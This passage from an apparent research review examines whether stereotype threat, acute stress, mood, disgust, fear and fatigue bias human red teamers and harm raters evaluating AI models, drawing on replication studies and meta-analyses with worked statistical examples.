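Nguyen called the overall result inconclusive. The studies varied so much that her estimated range for the true effect across settings included zero, and threat might have improved scores in some settings. She could not identify which conditions explained the variation.

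## What replications and meta-analyses of stereotype threat found

Nguyen's average came mostly from small experiments. Over the past dozen years, researchers have run much larger ones, often choosing their hypotheses and analyses in advance, and most have found little or no drop in scores. Defenders of the theory reply that these larger experiments left out conditions it requires.

### Women and girls in mathematics

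*The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores* (Flore, Mulder and Wicherts, 2019) reports an experiment with 2,064 Dutch pupils, most aged 13 or 14, in 86 classes. It was a registered report and the largest classroom experiment on gender and stereotype threat up to then. Each pupil had 20 minutes to solve 20 multiple-choice problems. Before starting, half the pupils read that boys and girls had performed differently on the test in the past, and the other half read that they had performed equally well.

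The researchers tried to set up conditions that favored the theory. They chose classes from the two highest levels of Dutch secondary education, where pupils were more likely to care about their results. They also kept boys in the room and took marks off for wrong answers, because earlier studies with these features had found larger effects.

Girls who read about a difference did no worse than the other girls. The researchers found no larger effect among girls who cared more about mathematics, identified more strongly with their gender or were more anxious about mathematics. They also found no effect on the ten hardest problems. Finally, they compared four hypotheses. If all four were equally likely before the study, the results put the probability that the threat affected nobody's score at 96.3%, and the probability that it lowered only the girls' scores at 3.4%.

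The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of the theory. The threatening text did not say which sex had done better, and only a small share of the girls thought that boys usually did. But the result was the same when Flore and colleagues looked only at those girls. The test did not count towards anyone's grade, and it was not extremely hard, since pupils got about 60% of the answers right. The researchers also planned the sample to detect a *d* of 0.3, so they could have missed a much smaller effect.

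In the *Registered Replication Report*, Stoevenbelt and colleagues repeated Johns and colleagues' 2005 experiment and compared 822 women. Those who expected a test of gender differences scored 0.006 standard deviations lower than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 lower to 0.14 higher. The original estimate of this difference, from 45 women, was 0.82. The new interval excludes even the modest average effects of 0.17 to 0.24 that Nguyen found for women. Women scored 0.37 standard deviations lower than men, but the instructions did not significantly change that gap.

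These figures come from eight replications with 1,502 participants. A later version of the report, with nine replications and 1,709 participants, reaches the same conclusion, according to a Russian commentary that quotes it at length, *СТЕРЕОТИПЫ НЕ ВЛИЯЮТ НА ЖЕНСКУЮ УСПЕШНОСТЬ В МАТЕМАТИКЕ?* ("Do stereotypes not affect women's success in mathematics?"). Toni Schmader, one of the original researchers, supplied the 2005 materials and data and advised on the design, so the replicators are unlikely to have misunderstood the procedure. However, they wrote new mathematics tests because they were unsure how the American questions would work in Europe. They acknowledge that these tests may have been too easy to produce the effect. Many students also did not finish, which makes it harder to judge how difficult the problems were.

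### Asian American women and Black students

In 2014, two teams repeated Shih, Pittinsky and Ambady's experiment on Asian American women, using the same registered protocol. *A Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility* found no significant effect in its full sample, but the original pattern returned when women who did not know the stereotypes were excluded. Moon and Roeder (2014), in *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, found no effect, and none of the conditions they had expected to matter explained why.

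It makes sense that a stereotype would affect only people who know it, and the first team had planned to measure this. But the result appeared in only one of the two replications, so it needs a third replication before anyone relies on it.

Fewer large studies have tested stereotype threat based on race. In *The effect of stereotypes on black college test scores*, Alston, Darity and colleagues (2022) gave students at a historically Black university in Texas 18 verbal questions from the GRE. They reminded some students of their race before the test and varied whether the session was run by a Black woman or by a White man, whom they expected to be more threatening. Neither the reminder nor the experimenter significantly affected the number of correct answers.

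Alston and colleagues chose a historically Black university, where stereotype threat might be weaker than at the mostly White universities where most earlier experiments took place. Students at historically Black universities have more diverse teachers and see more people like themselves succeed. The result may therefore not apply to a Black student or red teamer who is the only Black person in the room.

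*Racial Identity, Local Majority Status, and Stereotype Threat* describes a smaller experiment at a historically Black university that measured risk-taking instead of correct answers. Telling some of the 60 Black participants that the task measured their abilities had no significant overall effect on the risks they took. The effect did seem to depend on how participants thought about their racial identity. But the researchers also varied the experimenter's race and the institution running the study, and 60 people are too few to establish such a complicated pattern.

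In *An investigation of stereotype threat as an insight into the replication crisis*, Booth (2025) found that individual experimenters could change the strength and even the direction of a result, and suggested that some researchers had mistaken these individual differences for an effect of the experimenter's sex. If one man and one woman each lead a red-teaming session and the findings differ, the cause could be their sex or any other difference between them.

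### How small studies inflate an average

A meta-analyst can look for signs of missing results by comparing experiments of different sizes. The standard error of an experiment is the typical distance between its result and the true effect that chance alone would produce. With *n* people in each of two groups, the standard error of *d* is roughly

SE ≈ √(2/n)

The standard error of a standardized mean difference is about 0.32 with 20 people per group and 0.10 with 200. Results from small experiments should therefore vary more than results from large ones, but around the same average. If small experiments find larger effects on average, this is called a small-study effect, and publication bias can cause it.

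One way to detect the problem is to fit a straight line through the results:

d = a + b × SE

Here *b* measures how quickly effects grow as experiments get less precise, and *a* is the predicted effect in an experiment so large that its standard error is zero. Suppose experiments with 20 people per group find an average drop of 0.48, with a standard error of 0.32, and those with 200 find 0.15, with a standard error of 0.10. Then *b* is (0.48 − 0.15) / (0.32 − 0.10), or 1.5, and *a* is 0.15 − 1.5 × 0.10, or zero. A simple average of the two results would give an estimated drop of about 0.3, while the line gives an estimate of zero.

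The line can also mislead. Researchers who run small experiments may choose participants more carefully or remind them more strongly of the stereotype, in which case the larger effects in those experiments could be real.

Flore and Wicherts (2015) analysed experiments on schoolgirls and found an average drop of 0.22, with large differences between studies. They also found several signs of publication bias and concluded that it might seriously distort this part of the literature. The Dutch experiment, which Flore and Wicherts helped to run, is consistent with that conclusion. Zigerell (2017) reanalysed the data from Nguyen and Ryan's 2008 meta-analysis and found a small-study effect. He concluded that publication bias may have inflated the average, though different corrections give different estimates of how much.

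### Tests with real consequences

A laboratory test may matter too little to threaten anyone, so a few researchers have used real tests. Stricker and Ward used two American tests that count towards college credit or placement, and asked half the students for their ethnicity and gender before the test and half afterwards. If the questions bring a stereotype to mind, women who answer them first should do worse than women who answer them afterwards.

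Inglis and O'Hagan (2022), in *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment*, describe a dispute over the 1996 Advanced Placement calculus exam, where the placement of a question about gender affected men's and women's scores differently. Stricker and Ward considered the difference too small to matter in practice, while Danaher and Crandall argued that it could deprive thousands of young women of college credit every year. Both positions are reasonable, since a tiny average change can push many people across a pass mark. But Danaher and Crandall's concern depends on the effect being real, and Inglis and O'Hagan found no evidence that moving the gender question made a difference in a British school mathematics competition.

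Shewach, Sackett and Quint (2019) examined how much stereotype threat could lower scores on admissions and employment tests. They excluded experiments with features that a real test would not have, such as telling people that their group does worse. In the remaining 45 samples, with 3,532 people, threat lowered scores by an average of 0.14 standard deviations. In the few studies that used real tests or paid people for doing well, the average was between zero and 0.14. They also found evidence of publication bias. They concluded that the effects "range from negligible to small", as Dolan (2019) reported in *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat*.

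Shewach and colleagues estimated that the true effect varied between settings around the average loss of 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.31. If the effect follows a bell curve, threat would raise scores in about a third of settings. An organiser who wanted to correct for it would first have to find out whether threat raised or lowered scores in their setting.

Some members of a red team might instead perform better because of a stereotype about another group, an effect called stereotype lift. *Stereotype Lift and Stereotype Threat Effects on Subgroup Mean Differences* (2024) estimates the average lift at 0.09 standard deviations and attributes most of the gap between groups' test scores to causes other than threat or lift.

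### The defenders' reply

Murphy, whose 2026 essay is the fullest recent defence of the theory, accepts that many early studies were too small. Her main objection is that critics confuse an experience with one of its possible results. She says that stereotype threat lowers performance only when three conditions hold together:

1. The concern is active. Something in the situation makes the person worry about how others will see or treat her because of a stereotype.
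2. The stakes are high, either for the person's future, as in a college entrance test, or for her identity, as when she doesn't want people to think her group is stupid.
3. The task is very hard. It takes the person to the limit of her ability, so that losing some working memory makes a difference.

Setting up the first condition can be difficult. Murphy says that if someone at dinner with friends asked how she felt about being a woman, she would answer cheerfully, but the same question in a room full of male physicists would make her wonder why they were asking. An experimenter who copies the wording of a question may therefore fail to reproduce the worry.

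She also argues that the effect has changed over time. She cites a meta-analysis, accepted for publication as a registered report, in which the effect on women's mathematics scores has faded while the effect of race persists. She believes this is because stereotypes about women's mathematical ability have weakened and stereotypes about Black people's intelligence have not.

That would explain why the Dutch girls were unaffected. But Inzlicht doubts the cultural explanation, and says other psychologists found that the stereotype about girls and mathematics was never very strong and has barely changed. Better methods could also explain the trend. Most of the large preregistered experiments have been on women and mathematics, so any inflated effects would have shrunk there first. *Protocol for a meta-analysis of stereotype threat in African Americans* (Warne and Larsen, 2024) describes a plan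 for a separate analysis of the evidence on race, which could help distinguish these explanations.

The evidence that people experience threat is stronger. In *How Do You Measure a Threat in the Air?*, Kroeper, Hernandez-Colmenares and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire about people's worries in a particular setting, including whether others will stereotype them, whether they belong and whether they will be treated fairly. Across nine studies with 8,533 people, they found these worries in many social groups, but only under certain conditions. Murphy, a co-author, expects the questionnaire to stop researchers from talking past one another. Researchers could use it to check whether an experiment made people worry, but it does not show that worried people perform worse.

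The Russian commentary cites a 2024 meta-analysis by von Hippel and colleagues in which employees who felt more stereotype threat performed worse at their jobs (a correlation of −0.35) and were more exhausted (0.31). These correlations are much larger than the experimental effects, but their cause is less clear. Threat may make people work badly, but struggling at work may also make people worry more about how colleagues see them, and a hostile manager could cause both the worry and a poor appraisal.

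Researchers still report positive results. PsyPost's *White people may dance worse under stereotype threat* describes an experiment in which White Americans scored lower on a rhythm-based dancing game after being reminded of the stereotype that they have no rhythm. The effect may be stronger for stereotypes that schools have not spent decades trying to counter, but one experiment is weak evidence for that, and later replications have often failed to reproduce small, surprising results like this one.

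### What would count against the theory

The three conditions are a reasonable account of when worry should affect performance, but defenders would dismiss too much evidence if they applied them only to failed replications. The students in Johns and colleagues' original experiment were not sitting an entrance exam either. If the stakes in the replication were too low for a fair test, they were probably too low in 2005 as well, which would make the original result hard to explain. As a reader commented under Inzlicht's essay, Steele and Aronson did not measure how much their students cared about the subject, though this is important in the theory.

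A better argument for the theory is that the replicators' new tests may have been easier for their students than the old test was for Johns and colleagues' students. But the Dutch researchers found no effect on their ten hardest problems. Nguyen's meta-analysis did find larger effects on harder tests, although most of its studies were susceptible to the publication bias that Zigerell later identified.

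Effects are also close to zero in real exams, even though these have high stakes and many are hard. Flore and colleagues note that everyone may already feel threatened in a real exam, which would leave researchers with no calm group for comparison. That could be true, but if laboratory tests don't count because the stakes are too low, and real exams don't count because the threat is always there, no ordinary experiment can show that the theory is wrong.

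To test the claim about performance, researchers could use Kroeper's questionnaire to check that one group was more worried than the other. They could choose problems that similar students had found very hard, and offer enough money to make the result matter. They would also have to say in advance how large a drop they expected. If the worried group then did just as well as the other, the claim would have failed under its own conditions. Murphy's list is a start on the advance predictions that *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance* asks for, but she does not say how hard the test must be, how high the stakes must be or how large an effect to expect.

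The most promising test so far is a study of Black American students by the Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of psychology laboratories. *Stereotype Threat in Black College Students Across Many Operationalizations* (Forscher, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), a registered report, describes a plan to test about 2,700 students at 27 sites, using three procedures that might increase threat and three that might reduce it. The researchers planned to use results as they came in to find out which procedures gave the strongest evidence of a drop in scores. Replications are often criticized for using the wrong procedure, but if none of these lowered scores, it would be difficult to argue that the researchers had simply picked a bad one.

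The Accelerator selected the study in 2018. In *Using crowdfunding to finish the largest stereotype threat project* (October 2022), Coles asked the public for donations to complete it. According to a December 2024 update quoted in the comments on Inzlicht's essay, the team was working on the final analyses. In June 2026, the Accelerator's page for the project, *PSA005*, listed the plan but no results.

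### Which conditions a red-team exercise meets

None of these experiments involved people red-teaming an AI model, so researchers can use the theory to decide where to look for an effect but not to estimate its size. Red-team exercises vary widely in how closely they meet Murphy's conditions.

The difficulty of red teaming depends on the target. The crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's models in 2022 reported succeeding about 35% of the time, usually after only a few turns, so few of them can have been working at the limit of their ability. Finding a serious flaw in a 2026 model is much harder after its developer has used hundreds of thousands of hours of chip time to look for one. Even so, a red teamer usually has more freedom than a student in an exam. She can keep notes, write a program to try variations, ask a colleague or come back the next day, all of which make reduced working memory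 less of a handicap. A timed contest in which she works alone is closer to the conditions of the experiments.

The stakes vary as well. An anonymous worker on Mechanical Turk has a few dollars to lose and nobody watching her. A contractor who hopes to be rehired has more to lose, as does someone whose name appears in a public ranking. The only woman at a live event may also feel that others will treat her failure as evidence about women, which raises the stakes for her even if her income doesn't depend on the result.

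Worry about confirming a stereotype is probably the condition that red-team exercises most often fail to meet. Writing prompts at home does not in itself remind anyone of a stereotype. A sign-up form that asks about gender might, but the tests by Stricker and Ward and by Inglis and O'Hagan give little reason to expect a form alone to have much effect. A room where nearly everyone belongs to another group, or a colleague who doubts a participant's ability, seems more likely to cause worry. An organiser looking for stereotype threat should therefore look first at small, competitive live events with a hard target, and worry much less about anonymous crowdwork.

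It also matters which stereotype applies. For women, the relevant stereotype is probably that they are less technical than men. The closest evidence is on women and mathematics, where the largest experiments found no effect, although stereotypes about hackers may be stronger than those about mathematicians. For Black red teamers, it might be the stereotype about intelligence, and Murphy reports that effects persist for that stereotype. Older red teamers might worry that colleagues think they are slow or forgetful, and a few experiments have reported that older people score lower on memory tests when under stereotype threat.

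The task can also change which stereotype applies. A woman trying to exploit a model's coding tools may worry that others doubt her technical skill. If the organiser asks her to look for sexist abuse instead, colleagues may assume she is an expert. Like the South Korean graduates of regional universities, she would be welcome for the same identity that usually counts against her. That could make her more confident, or add pressure to live up to expectations, as Cheryan and Bodenhausen's experiment suggests.

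These differences make it less likely that stereotype threat would bias the findings of a whole team. If one member in ten meets all three conditions and performs 0.14 standard deviations worse as a result, the team's average performance falls by 0.014 standard deviations. The average would fall by the full 0.14 only if everyone were affected, which might happen if an organiser recruited the whole team from one stereotyped group and told them the exercise tested their ability. A small average loss could still matter if the affected person was the only one likely to find a particular flaw.

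Harm ratings don't fit the three conditions well. A rater choosing between a 2 and a 3 is not usually at the limit of her ability, though she may still feel threatened in Murphy's sense. A White rater's worry about seeming racist might raise her scores for racist output, while a Black rater's worry about seeming oversensitive might lower his. These shifts could partly cancel out on a mixed panel but add up on a panel drawn from one group.

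## Stress, mood and fatigue in search and judgement

Stereotype threat would probably affect only a few members of a red team. A tight deadline or a week of reading abuse could affect all of them, and then averaging their results would not remove even a small effect. Psychologists have seldom studied these states in red teamers, but they have measured two abilities that red teaming needs: searching for new lines of attack, and judging how wrong or risky something is. A state could impair one without affecting the other.

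### How experimenters create stress

The best-known procedure for inducing stress is the Trier Social Stress Test. Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, used a group version, in which people gave a speech as if at a job interview and then repeatedly subtracted numbers in their heads. A simpler method, the cold pressor test, has people hold one hand in cold water for up to three minutes, while a control group uses warm water. Cold water alone raises heart rate and blood pressure but, according to Parslow and Rose, not cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. If the experimenter also watches and films the participant, cortisol rises too.

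Experiments on stress use pain, fear of being judged, or both. They cover only acute stress, which passes within hours, because researchers can hardly assign people to months of strain. They therefore reveal little about a contractor who has been reading violent text for that long.

### Remembering a plan and changing it

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined 51 experiments covering 2,486 people. Executive functions are the abilities people use to control their thinking. They include working memory, the ability to switch between rules, and inhibition (holding back a response or ignoring a distraction).

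Stress lowered working memory by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.33). The drop was 0.30 on tasks with a heavy memory load and 0.05 on the others, which was not significant. A red teamer in the middle of a long attack has to remember what story she has told the model, which requests it refused and what she is working towards. This puts a fair load on her memory, though she can reread the transcript.

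The loss of flexibility was larger, at 0.30, but the interval ran from 0.02 to 0.58. In a typical test of flexibility, people sort cards by a rule that changes during the task, and the relevant error is continuing to use the old rule. A red-teamer making the same error would keep rewording a role-play prompt long after it had stopped working. The estimate comes from only six experiments with 280 people in total. Shields and colleagues calculated that a single experiment would need 330 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size.

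Later experiments have not clarified much. In *Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function*, Guo found that the group version of the Trier test impaired working memory but not flexibility or inhibition. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* (2023) reports that stress briefly made people better at switching between tasks.

The 2016 analysis found no overall effect of stress on inhibition. Stress seemed to make people better at holding back a response (by 0.30) and worse at ignoring distractions (by 0.21). Dang (2017), in a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, objected that this split depended on misclassifying several tasks. Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the categories as based on earlier research. Neither result is much use to an organiser until that dispute is settled.

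Shields and colleagues also tested for small-study effects, a possible sign of publication bias. The result for working memory was borderline (p = 0.076) and weakened when they left out one small experiment with a very large effect (p = 0.118). They concluded that bias was unlikely to explain their findings. That conclusion is a little generous, since 49 of the 51 experiments had appeared in peer-reviewed papers and such tests often miss bias when there are few studies. Still, the working memory result is based on 34 experiments and is the best-supported finding here about stress and search.

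The analysis implies, though, that the true effect of stress on working memory varied between experiments, with a standard deviation of about 0.33. If the effects follow a bell curve around an average drop of 0.20, stress would improve working memory in more than a quarter of settings.

Severity explains some of the variation. Shields and colleagues graded stressors on a five-step scale, with upsetting videos at the bottom, the Trier test one step from the top, and an hour as a mock prisoner of war at the top. Each step added about 0.13 to the loss of working memory. Reading a model's unpleasant output at home is presumably near the bottom, and attacking a model on stage in front of judges is nearer the Trier test. In the most carefully controlled experiments with heavy memory loads, the predicted drop reached 0.52. But Shields and colleagues chose the factors behind that prediction by searching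 for the strongest ones, which tends to exaggerate the effect.

An organiser could not use cortisol measurements to tell which evaluators' work had suffered from stress. Stressors that raised cortisol more did not impair memory more. In experiments where people took cortisol, the average effect on executive functions was close to zero.

### Thinking of new attacks

Psychologists usually test creativity by asking people for ideas, such as unusual uses for a brick, and scoring the number and originality of their answers. The task resembles the start of an attack, when a red teamer needs an approach that nobody has tried.

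The effect of stress on creativity seems to depend on the amount of stress. *The Relationship Between Stressors and Creativity* (Byron, Khazanchi and Nazarian, 2010) combined 76 experiments. People who expected a mild evaluation were more creative than people who expected none, while people who expected a severe one were less creative. One plausible reason is that a little scrutiny makes people try harder, while a lot takes up attention they need for the task. The more stress people felt unable to control, the less creative they were.

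The newest analysis, *The double-edged sword of stress* (Huang and Yu, 2025), supports part of that pattern. It estimated that stress lowered creative performance by 0.20 on average. The threat of being judged lowered it by only 0.08, which was not significant. Mild social threats raised creativity slightly, but not significantly, and severe ones lowered it. Time pressure and physical stress lowered it by an average of 0.45. Among adults, time pressure was the most harmful stressor, while competition, if anything, seemed to help.

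If these results carry over to red-teaming, organisers should worry more about the short time limits that crowdworkers often face than about a public leaderboard. However, a short limit reduces the number of ideas even among calm people, because they have less time to think. To attribute a difference to stress, a study would need to give calm and stressed teams the same amount of time.

Being left out may matter too. Zhang, Lin and Sun (2025), in *Meta-analysis of the relationship between social exclusion and creativity*, found a correlation of −0.19 between the two across 22,781 people, with an interval from −0.25 to −0.12. This is relevant to the lone outsider at a live event, but part of the research concerns people excluded for a long time, who may differ from others in many ways besides how they feel.

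*A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research* (Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad, 2008) analysed 102 effect sizes. People in a good mood were more creative than people in a neutral one (*r* = 0.15, or a *d* of about 0.3). Creativity did not differ significantly between negative and neutral moods (*r* = −0.03) or between good and bad moods (*r* = 0.04). The last result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that good moods increase creativity.

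The researchers' explanation is that moods differ in energy as well as in pleasantness. Anger and excitement are activating, while sadness and calm are not. In the model that the same three psychologists proposed in *Hedonic tone and activation in the mood-creativity link* (2008), activating moods produce more ideas, and more original ones, than deactivating moods do. Pleasant activating moods do this by helping people switch flexibly between different kinds of idea, and unpleasant ones by making people persist in exploring one kind. Fear is also activating, but the meta-analysis linked it to less creativity, perhaps because fearful people are trying to avoid something.

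Whether testers search flexibly or persistently would affect what a red team reports. Suppose two testers each make 40 attacks. A cheerful one tries eight approaches five times each, and an irritated one tries two approaches twenty times each. Their success rates could be identical, but the cheerful tester would be more likely to discover an unexpected weakness, and the irritated one would be more likely to break through a defence that fails only occasionally.

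*The relationship between anger and creative performance* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 effect sizes from 2,413 people and found a correlation of 0.18 between the two, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.25. The link was stronger for malevolent creativity, which means thinking of original ways to cause harm, and when experimenters made people angry by having them imagine something. Red teamers who play harassers do something quite similar. If the finding holds for them, anger would help their search, and an employer who kept them calm might get slightly fewer attacks from them.

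It may not hold, because the experiments on anger disagree considerably and an idea that a judge finds original may not work on a model. The benefit of good moods has some newer support from *Effects of positive affect and humor on divergent thinking* (Lee, Kenworthy and Paulus, 2022), which again found that people in a good mood did better than people in a neutral one. But most of the experiments in the 2008 meta-analysis date from before registered reports became common, and *Toward a dynamic social process view* (Rösemeier, Hu and Nijstad, 2025) concludes that the field still lacks a systematic understanding of how feelings affect creativity. Nijstad also co-wrote the 2008 papers, so this criticism comes partly from within that research.

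### Stress and risky choices

Stress might affect whether a red teamer takes the risk of dropping a reliable attack to try one that is unlikely to work. It might also affect whether company staff take a different kind of risk by deciding that a borderline flaw needn't delay a release.

*Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016) combined 32 data sets with 1,829 people. Stress made people seek rewards and take risks slightly more, by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.26 in tasks where taking risks was a bad strategy and 0.01 in the others. So stress may affect people's ability to notice that a gamble isn't paying off more than it affects their appetite for risk.

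Parslow and Rose then ran a preregistered experiment with 194 people, more than in most earlier experiments. Participants chose between pairs of coin-toss gambles. The stressed and calm groups did not differ significantly in how much risk they took, and a further analysis favoured the conclusion that stress had no effect. This is evidence against a medium or large effect, but only weak evidence against an effect of 0.17, because the experiment had a 90% chance of detecting an effect only if it was 0.47 or larger.

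Parslow and Rose also list 16 similar experiments, with conflicting results. Five found no effect, five found more risk-taking in at least some participants, and three found less. In the other three, the direction depended on sex, the size of the risk or how long ago the stress began. Anyone who wants to correct a red team's decisions for stress would therefore have trouble knowing which direction to adjust them.

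Their explanation for some of this confusion, that random mistakes can look like a change of preference, is also useful for harm ratings. Someone who prefers the riskier gamble but sometimes presses the wrong button will seem more cautious than she is, because her mistakes can only add cautious choices.

When most outputs are harmless, carelessness inflates the number of flaws recorded, and this can also happen on a scale from 0 to 4. Suppose 10% of transcripts deserve a 3 or a 4, which count as successes, and an exhausted rater scores one transcript in ten at random. Two of the five possible scores count as successes, so she will record a success rate of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40%, or 13%. She doesn't lean towards harsh scores, but adding more raters like her would not bring the figure down to 10%.

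### Disgust and moral judgement

Disgust is a good emotion for studying whether a feeling from one source can affect a judgement about something else, because evaluators feel it often and psychologists can induce it without involving any moral wrong. Many psychologists have argued that people mistake this incidental disgust for a reaction to whatever they are judging, and so condemn it more harshly.

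Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) gave each of 57 people a bitter drink, a sweet drink or water and then asked how wrong certain acts were. People given the bitter drink judged the acts much more harshly than those given water (*d* = 1.09) or the sweet drink (*d* = 1.22).

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished tests of whether disgust from an unrelated source makes moral judgements harsher. The average effect size was 0.11, and the effect was strongest when the disgust came from a taste or smell. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average to −0.01. They add that even 0.11 is an upper limit on the true effect because many of the experiments had flaws.

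Eleven teams in the United States and Europe then repeated the drinks experiment. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, by Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, reports the combined results for 1,137 people. Participants rated six stories from 0 to 100, including one about a man who cooks and eats his dead dog and one about a politician who takes bribes. Every confidence interval in the meta-analysis included zero. The theory predicts harsher ratings after the bitter drink than after either water or the sweet drink, and one further analysis found the difference from water but not from the sweet drink. The original experiment had found a particularly large effect among its 19 conservatives, but the replications, which included 142 conservatives, did not confirm it.

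The replications used different brands of drink in different countries, and each of the researchers knew the result of at least one replication before the team registered its plan for combining the results. Neither problem seems likely to have hidden an effect anywhere near 1.

Lasting differences between people look more substantial. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found that people who are easily disgusted also tend to judge moral violations more harshly, with a correlation of 0.23 across 72,443 people. As Landy and Goodwin point out about earlier research of this kind, either tendency could cause the other, or political conservatism could contribute to both. Even so, a manager who wants consistent scores has more reason to ask who the raters are than whether the last transcript disgusted them.

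These laboratory experiments concern disgust caused by something other than what is being judged. A rater's disgust at the output she is rating may be part of recognising what is wrong with it. The results are relevant to cases where that disgust lingers as she moves on to a harmless transcript.

### Fear, anger and perceived danger

Evaluators sometimes rate how likely an output is to lead to harm, which is a judgement about risk more than about wrongness. The kind of negative emotion they feel may matter a great deal here. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, Anger, and Risk*, found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safe options, while angry people made optimistic estimates and preferred gambles. They argued that fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, and anger with a sense of certainty and control, and that people carry that outlook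 into their next judgement.

Lerner and three colleagues tested the idea again on 973 Americans shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They randomly assigned people to think about what made them afraid or what made them angry. The fear group judged the risks of terrorism and of unrelated dangers to be higher than the anger group did.

The result for fear has held up reasonably well. *The Influence of Fear on Risk Taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 68 samples totalling 9,544 people and found that fear was associated with higher estimates of risk and fewer risky choices. The average correlation was 0.22, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.45. But the average includes people with lasting anxiety as well as people whom experimenters frightened, and the correlation varied widely between studies, so the average is probably a poor guide to how temporary fear affects a rater.

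If the effect applies to severity ratings, a rater frightened by a convincing plan for a poisoning might overrate the danger of the next output, and one who is furious with her manager might underrate it. Both would give the same answer if asked whether they were "stressed", so that question would not reveal the difference, and averaging their ratings would hide it. The report's findings would change much only if the whole panel shared the same fear or anger, which could happen after an alarming news story.

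### Tired raters

Ego depletion, the supposed running down of self-control, was once the standard psychological account of mental fatigue. A 2010 meta-analysis put the average effect at 0.62, larger than almost any other effect in this literature. Large groups of laboratories later tested it with methods fixed in advance.

Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories. Some participants first did a tedious task that required them to hold back responses to certain words, while others did an easier version. The effect size on a second test of self-control was 0.04, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Defenders of ego-depletion theory objected that the first task was not depleting enough. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the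 Ego-Depletion Effect*, therefore used procedures that experts on the theory had helped to choose. They tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found a nonsignificant effect of 0.06. A third project, also from 2021, found a significant effect of only 0.10.

Inzlicht's doubts about ego depletion look justified, at least for short tasks. A few minutes of self-restraint won't noticeably change how someone rates the next transcript. However, most of these experiments took less than an hour, so their results may not apply to a full working day.

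Long, monotonous tasks do reliably make people miss more of what they are watching for. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, investigated why radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and occasionally made a double jump. Within half an hour they were missing noticeably more of the double jumps. Researchers have since found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in a wide range of monitoring tasks. Losing a night's sleep also makes lapses of attention much more common, though it seems to harm the accuracy of reasoning less.

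A rater can miss more harmful outputs for two different reasons, and signal detection theory separates them. Let H be the share of harmful outputs that she flags and F the share of harmless outputs that she flags by mistake. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ (a different quantity from the effect size *d*) measures how well an evaluator tells harmful outputs from harmless ones, and *c* measures how strong the evidence of harm must be before she flags an output. Suppose she flags 84% of the harmful outputs and 16% of the harmless ones in the morning, and 69% and 7% in the afternoon. Her d′ is about 2 both times, so she tells them apart equally well, but *c* has risen from 0 to about 0.5. In a set of 100 harmful and 900 harmless outputs, she would flag 228 in the morning and 132 in the afternoon.

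Those numbers are invented, but criterion shifts of this kind do contribute to the vigilance decrement. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, traced the decrement to a stricter threshold, a weaker ability to discriminate and complete lapses of attention. A stricter threshold isn't necessarily a sign of tiredness, because people who have watched for an hour have learned that targets are rare, and it is sensible to demand more evidence for a rare event.

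Raters who work through a long queue of mostly harmless outputs are in much the same position as Mackworth's observers. The vigilance decrement should bias their findings in a fairly predictable direction, with more flaws missed as a shift goes on. Red teamers differ because they choose what to type next and get a reply each time. They may still overlook a harmful detail in a long answer, but the decrement gives much less reason to expect them to run out of ideas.

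### How the effects compare

Effects in the table are in standard deviations, except for correlations (*r*). A minus sign means less of the outcome. The last column shows which of the four steps of a red-team finding (choosing, persisting, rating and writing) each effect would influence.

| State | Outcome | Best estimate | How well it replicates | Step it would touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute stress | Working memory | −0.20 (−0.33 to −0.06) | Fairly well, but it varies with the severity of the stress and the load on memory | Persisting |
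| Acute stress | Flexibility | −0.30 (−0.58 to −0.02) | Uncertain; six experiments, and later results conflict | Choosing, persisting |
| Acute stress | Creative performance | −0.20 overall; −0.45 for time pressure and physical stress | Two meta-analyses agree that severe evaluation is worse than mild | Choosing, persisting |
| Good mood | Creative performance | *r* = 0.15 compared with a neutral mood | A newer experiment agrees; much of the evidence is old | Choosing, persisting |
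| Anger | Creative performance | *r* = 0.18 (0.11 to 0.25) | Positive on average, with conflicting experiments | Choosing, persisting |
| Acute stress | Risk-taking | 0.17 | Poorly; the direction varies | Choosing, writing |
| Incidental disgust | Harshness of moral judgement | 0.11, or −0.01 after correction for publication bias | Failed in an 11-study replication | Rating |
| Fear | Perceived risk and caution | *r* = 0.22, including lasting anxiety | Direction fairly consistent, size not | Rating, writing |
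| Brief use of self-control | Later self-control | 0.04 to 0.10 | Large projects found little or nothing | Persisting, rating |
| Long monitoring | Detection of rare targets | A decline within about half an hour; the size depends on the task | Well | Rating |

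## Experiments on professional network red teamers

Most of the experiments on stress, mood and fatigue used short tasks that required no special skill. The closest controlled experiments on skilled adversarial work come from penetration testing, in which professionals try to break into a computer network, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

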